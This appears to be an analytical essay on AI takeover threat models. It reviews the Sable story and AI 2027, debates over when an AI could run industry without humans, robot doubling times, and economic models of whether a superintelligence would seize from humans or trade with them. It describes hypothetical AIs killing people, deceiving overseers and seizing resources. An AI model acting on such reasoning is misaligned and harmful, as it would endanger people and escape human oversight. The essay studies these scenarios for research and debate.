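Yudkowsky and Soares offer their plot as an illustration. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, they explain that the story follows one of many routes to the same end, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They are more committed to the ending, in which the AI pushes technology close to its physical limits and takes stars apart for fuel. On another page of the site, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call it their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible, though they add that each particular technology is speculative.

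*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast. Its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking ["what would happen next"](AI 2027).

 

The AI 2027 team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the report's foreword, so the story moves faster than most of them expected, although the team has since moved its forecasts earlier. They stress that they are predicting this future, not recommending it. They compare forecasting what happens after the story's AIs surpass the best humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

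### Criticisms of the stories

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (Asterisk) that the Sable story depends on a fast takeoff, which the book does little to justify. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* (If Anyone Builds It) that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from the plausible ones. Sable's long struggle to expand fits that description, but the story still assumes a jump at the start, when a new training method gives one company an AI that nobody else can match.

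The video version removes some of the book's more unusual technology. In the video, Sable thinks in words and runs as many separate copies, while in the book it is more like one mind spread over 200,000 chips. AI in Context made these changes partly to show that a larger version of today's AI might be enough for a takeover. The changes also make the AI's unity less certain, since separate copies may not all keep to one plan.

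Other critics object to using stories as arguments. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and theory where readers would expect evidence (80,000 Hours lists this critique in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who finds Sable unconvincing to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But how powerful the AI would be is one of the things in dispute, and comparing stories can't settle it.

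Adding detail also makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely, as Yudkowsky himself warned in 2006. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has only an 11% chance, but readers consider the steps one at a time, and each seems likely.

Having many routes to takeover makes Sable more likely to succeed, but a requirement shared by every route limits how much. If ten routes were independent and each had an 11% chance of working, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one worked. But suppose every route needs machines that can replace human industry, and there is a 30% chance that an AI could build them before anyone stopped it. Then the total chance of success can't exceed 30%, however many routes there are.

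*AI 2027* gives a different reason for its detail. Its authors think they learned much more by working through each step than they would have from an abstract claim that a clever AI would "find a way". Detail also makes the weak points easier to find. For example, people in the story have cures for most diseases by 2029 but no defence against a pandemic in 2030. The story can explain this, because the same AI runs both medicine and government by then, but the explanation depends mostly on how people came to trust it. *AI 2027* says they would have done so even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist.

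### Running the world without people

An AI that killed everyone would have to do every job that kept it running. A power station can stop within days if nobody delivers fuel or makes repairs, whereas chips last for years. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year (an invented rate), the AI would still have 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. It would need to run the electricity supply from the first day, but it would have some time to learn to make chips.

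*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when an AI could manage all this. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep increasing its own population after every human had died. It would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, make chips, and maintain its power stations and robots. She thinks such an AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

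Lee's main reason is that machines take longer to spread than people expect. Six years earlier he had seen small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus, and they still aren't everywhere. He thinks today's humanoid robots are far behind the human body in handling objects, wear out too soon and cost too much to repair. Cotra suspects the robots' main weakness is poor control, which better AI could fix.

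They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of specialists know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on this work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is more convincing for chip factories than for their thousands of more ordinary suppliers, where automation would earn less. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots.

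An AI might rule long before it was self-sufficient, by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a few thousand such people might be enough if robots did the rest. Lee thinks tens of millions would be needed, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, including at places like a mine in Chile that produced something essential. Many workers in *AI 2027* have jobs like these in 2028, and as long as an AI needs them, they can stop it by refusing to work.

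### Robots that build robots

Robots could end this dependence if they could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. At present, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, but if robots did all the work, most output could go into further growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He takes official American tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and uses a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand while still supplying one another.

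With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years. Growth would be slower at first, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

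*AI 2027* reaches a similar doubling time of about a year by noting that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Binder's calculation is better evidence because it includes the suppliers, and cars can't be used to build another factory. *AI 2027* adds that some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, and imagines machines that eventually do the same. Living things show that such rates are physically possible, but reaching them with machines needs a great deal of new science, while a yearly doubling needs none.

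Manufacturers also have to build the first robots in the ordinary way. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, reports that they made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision gearboxes, which is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, output could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

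By contrast, the zones in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. That looks too fast for humanoids, but not for simpler machines, since manufacturers already made 16 million drones in 2025. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots.

Suppose an AI starts with a million robots and the industry needed to make more. If it built up to a billion robots working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as four billion people on a 40-hour week.

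| Doubling time | Robots after one year | Robots after three years | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 million | 2.8 million | 20 years |
| 1 year | 2 million | 8 million | 10 years |
| 6 months | 4 million | 64 million | 5 years |
| 1 month | 4.1 billion | Energy or materials run short first | 10 months |

Human help would make the robot population grow much faster. If human factories added a million robots a month to a population that doubled every year by itself, the total would reach a billion in just under six years instead of ten. An AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to keep trading with people, even if it could manage without them.

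Yudkowsky's warning that one missing part can limit the output of self-copying machines applies here too. If people had to supply the gearboxes and made enough for 500,000 robots a year, the AI would need about 2,000 years to build a billion robots. Killing those people would end production.

Not all of Binder's answers to common objections would hold if an AI had killed everyone. Lee worries that robots break down too often, but a robot that lasts a tenth as long is roughly like one that costs ten times as much, and Binder found that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly slow growth. That answer works with or without people. Binder also argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, since people could leave all their other jobs to do that one. But if the AI had killed everyone, no one would be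 left to do that task, and production would stop.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country with robots like these might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both follow the same growth path. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up until both economies double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as the other.

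However, if the rest of the world traded freely and excluded the leader, whichever side had the larger economy would grow faster, so the leader would need more than half of world output to win. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by a similar factor, the United States would have about 70%. If excluded from trade, it would also lose foreign goods that it can't yet make, such as the machines that print advanced chips, though a fast-growing economy might recover from that loss quickly.

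Forethought found diffusion the most convincing objection. AI is most valuable when it works with people, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the leading country. American companies would therefore want to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for instance, and the new robots would be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought concluded that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

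In a discussion of the analysis, Kokotajlo argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if takeoff were as fast as in *AI 2027* and nobody attacked or blockaded it. People without comparable AI, he said, would copy its products at human speed, and by the time they succeeded the products would be obsolete. Forethought replied that other countries would have AI too, and that once the leader's software stopped improving, they could catch up before most of the industrial growth happened.

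Who is right depends largely on how quickly industry doubles. If it doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as large, enough to take a country from 1% of world industry to about 39% if the others don't grow.

Forethought also considered a single company, which is closer to a single AI. A company could refuse every sale that helped its rivals, so diffusion would be less of a problem. But it would start with very little. If it acquired a trillion dollars' worth of factories and equipment and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world has. If it doubled them every year instead, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth after nine months. Forethought judged this route unlikely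 but possible, and later somewhat more plausible because AI might by then be well beyond human level.

### Whether to seize or to trade

In both stories, the AI eventually decides that people are worth more to it dead than alive. The economist Henry Thompson disputes this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), first posted in November 2025. He assumes that a superintelligence cares nothing for humans and wants what they produce, but argues that it would still usually do better to leave them productive.

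He starts with an AI that people can still punish, which trades because theft would cost it more. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to whichever AI takes least from them. In the harder case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It can then seize everything now, which gives it *S* this year but only *s* in each later year, because people with nothing left produce little. Or it can tax them and receive *T* every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it prefers to tax when

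*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI will tax as long as *δ* is at least 0.74. When *δ* is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 in total and seizing is worth 145. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software doesn't age.

An AI can be that patient only if its power is secure. An AI with a 10% chance each month of losing its power has only a 28% chance of still having it a year later, so its *δ* could be no higher than 0.28. With a *δ* that low, the AI in the example would seize everything. Close rivals, or people trying to shut an AI down, could therefore make it more dangerous.

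The more important assumption is that *s* is smaller than *T*, so the AI loses income if people stop producing. Robots could make that assumption false. Suppose the AI seizes everything and uses the land, metal and energy to run robots that produce 40 a year. The formula then requires *δ* to be at least 1.17, which is impossible, so even a perfectly patient AI prefers to seize. Patience is then bad for people, because a patient AI is more willing to invest in replacing them.

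Thompson argues that people would still be useful because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at everything might leave simple work to humans and use its own time for harder problems. Comparative advantage explains why both sides can gain from trade when each keeps what it owns, but a worker may still produce less than the AI could get from the land and energy that keep the worker alive. Horses could still pull carts after the engine arrived, but people stopped keeping most of them because their work was no longer worth the feed.

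His last case has the same weakness. The AI has only one chance to take anything, and people protect themselves by producing just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. This works if the AI values trading with people sufficiently more than ignoring them. As its robots improve, it gains less from the trade, and it may want the land whether or not anyone is producing on it.

Thompson's argument is therefore strongest for the period when an AI still needs human labour, which both stories include. Consensus-1 lets people live in luxury for a while, so good treatment at that stage would be weak evidence of what the AI would do later.

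Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to trade with people or steal from them, but might still harm them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay the AI to be more careful, and would have more reason to do so as the harm grew. But this would work only if people had something the AI wanted and could neither make nor take, and a self-sufficient AI might not want any such thing.
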